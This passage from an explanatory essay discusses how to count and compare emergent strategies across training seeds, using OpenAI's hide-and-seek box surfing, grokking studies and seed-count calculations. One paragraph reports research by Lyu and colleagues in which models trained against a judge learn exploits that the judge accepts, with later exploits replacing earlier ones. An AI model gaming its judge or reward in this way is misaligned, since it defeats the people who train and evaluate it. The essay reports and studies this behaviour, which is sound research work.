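Suppose that 16 of 20 runs reach ramp defense, 8 of those go on to box surfing, and 4 of those go on to surf defense. Surf defense then appears in 20 percent of all runs, which makes it look like a strategy that hiders rarely discover, but it appears in 50 percent of the runs where hiders face surfing seekers. The overall rate is the product of the rates at each step: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

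The conditional rate is fairer but less precise, because it uses fewer runs. Four successes in eight give an exact interval of 16 to 84 percent. If only one of OpenAI's three plotted runs had reached box surfing and the hiders in that run had then learned the defense, the rate would be one in one, with an interval of 2.5 to 100 percent.

Runs that reach surfing also differ in how much training they have left. The published figures for the main run put surf defense about 78 million episodes after surfing, if Quanta Magazine's figure of 458 million is correct. If the wait is exponentially distributed with that average and training stops at 500 million episodes, a run that begins surfing at 300 million has a 92 percent chance of reaching the defense, while one that begins at 480 million has a 23 percent chance. Comparing the two runs without accounting for the time left would make the second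 run's hiders look worse at learning the defense, even though they had much less time to learn it.

Box surfing can be counted in two ways. To learn how readily seekers find a way past locked ramps, a researcher should count only the runs where the hiders locked the ramps within the seekers' reach and left a box unlocked. To learn whether a new run is bound to produce box surfing, the researcher has to count every run, including those where the hiders pulled the ramps inside, because that is one way chance can prevent surfing.

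Such a run might not stay stuck, either. In some of the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, another exploit later replaced the first one to take hold. This happened in three of four runs in one set, 10 to 130 steps after the first exploit had taken over. In those cases the judge accepted the later exploit more often, so the model could still gain by switching. Hiders that already hide well behind their ramps would gain less by changing.

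### Seeds within one design

All the probabilities so far describe one fixed design, because changing the seed doesn't change the rules of the game. If agents learned to box surf in all 29 runs, that would be strong evidence about OpenAI's game but no evidence about a game in which agents can't push themselves along while standing on a box.

A zero count has the same limit. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a very small language model on an arithmetic task with ten seeds, using only about 8 percent of the possible problems as training data. None of the ten runs learned the general rule. When the training data covered 40 percent, the same model learned the task almost perfectly. The ten failures had made the task look beyond the model's ability, and ten more seeds at 8 percent would have made that wrong conclusion look more certain.

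Ootani's experiments also show that the seed alone doesn't determine how a run turns out. Changing only the number of processor threads, which slightly changes how a computer rounds its sums, flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Some runs that had learned the rule now failed, and others did the reverse, so the overall success rate hardly changed. OpenAI trained on many machines at once, so repeating one of its three seeds might not reproduce the original run. The share of runs that reach box surfing would therefore be a more stable measure than which particular seeds lead to it.

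A single count can also mix the effects of design and chance. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems (57 percent), and none of the 12 runs on easy problems developed one. But the 21 runs used seven different judges, and each of the three seed numbers came with a different dose of planted exploits. Exploits took hold in all three runs with one judge and in one of three with the model that judge was made from. That one run used the only seed whose doses had raised an exploit's exposure above the level at which exploits took hold in the main runs, so the difference between seeds was at least partly due to design rather than chance.

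A laboratory's chance of seeing surfing also depends on whether it varies the design or only the seed. Suppose that half of all plausible designs allow surfing and produce it in two runs out of three, and that the other half never produce it. The average rate is one in three. If the laboratory trains ten runs and picks a new design at random for each, it has a 98 percent chance of seeing surfing. If it picks one design at random and trains ten seeds of it, the chance is 50 percent, and more seeds would barely raise it, because half of the designs never produce surfing.

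As Zhao and colleagues made their models larger, the share of seeds that learned to add longer numbers mostly rose gradually. But models with only one layer failed on longer numbers however wide they were. These results suggest that a design can make success impossible, possible for some seeds or nearly certain, so a count at one setting gives the rate only at that setting. A count of surfing runs in OpenAI's main environment wouldn't show whether a slightly smaller network or a slightly emptier arena would still produce surfing most of the time.

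Measuring small differences between designs takes many seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of agent in a simple grid world and calculates how many seeds each type of conclusion requires. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points in final test success takes 11 seeds. Detecting the same difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all takes 93, and detecting a five-point difference in that share takes 369. Like learning the task, reaching surfing is a yes-or-no outcome for each run, and such outcomes carry much less information per run than a score.

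Large differences are far easier to establish. Suppose a laboratory trained four seeds with random walls and four without, and box surfing appeared in all four runs with walls and in none of the others. If walls made no difference, all four successes would fall in the group with walls only 1 time in 70. Eight long runs could therefore test whether random walls matter as much as OpenAI's comparison of environments suggests, although the success rate with walls could still be anywhere between 40 and 100 percent.
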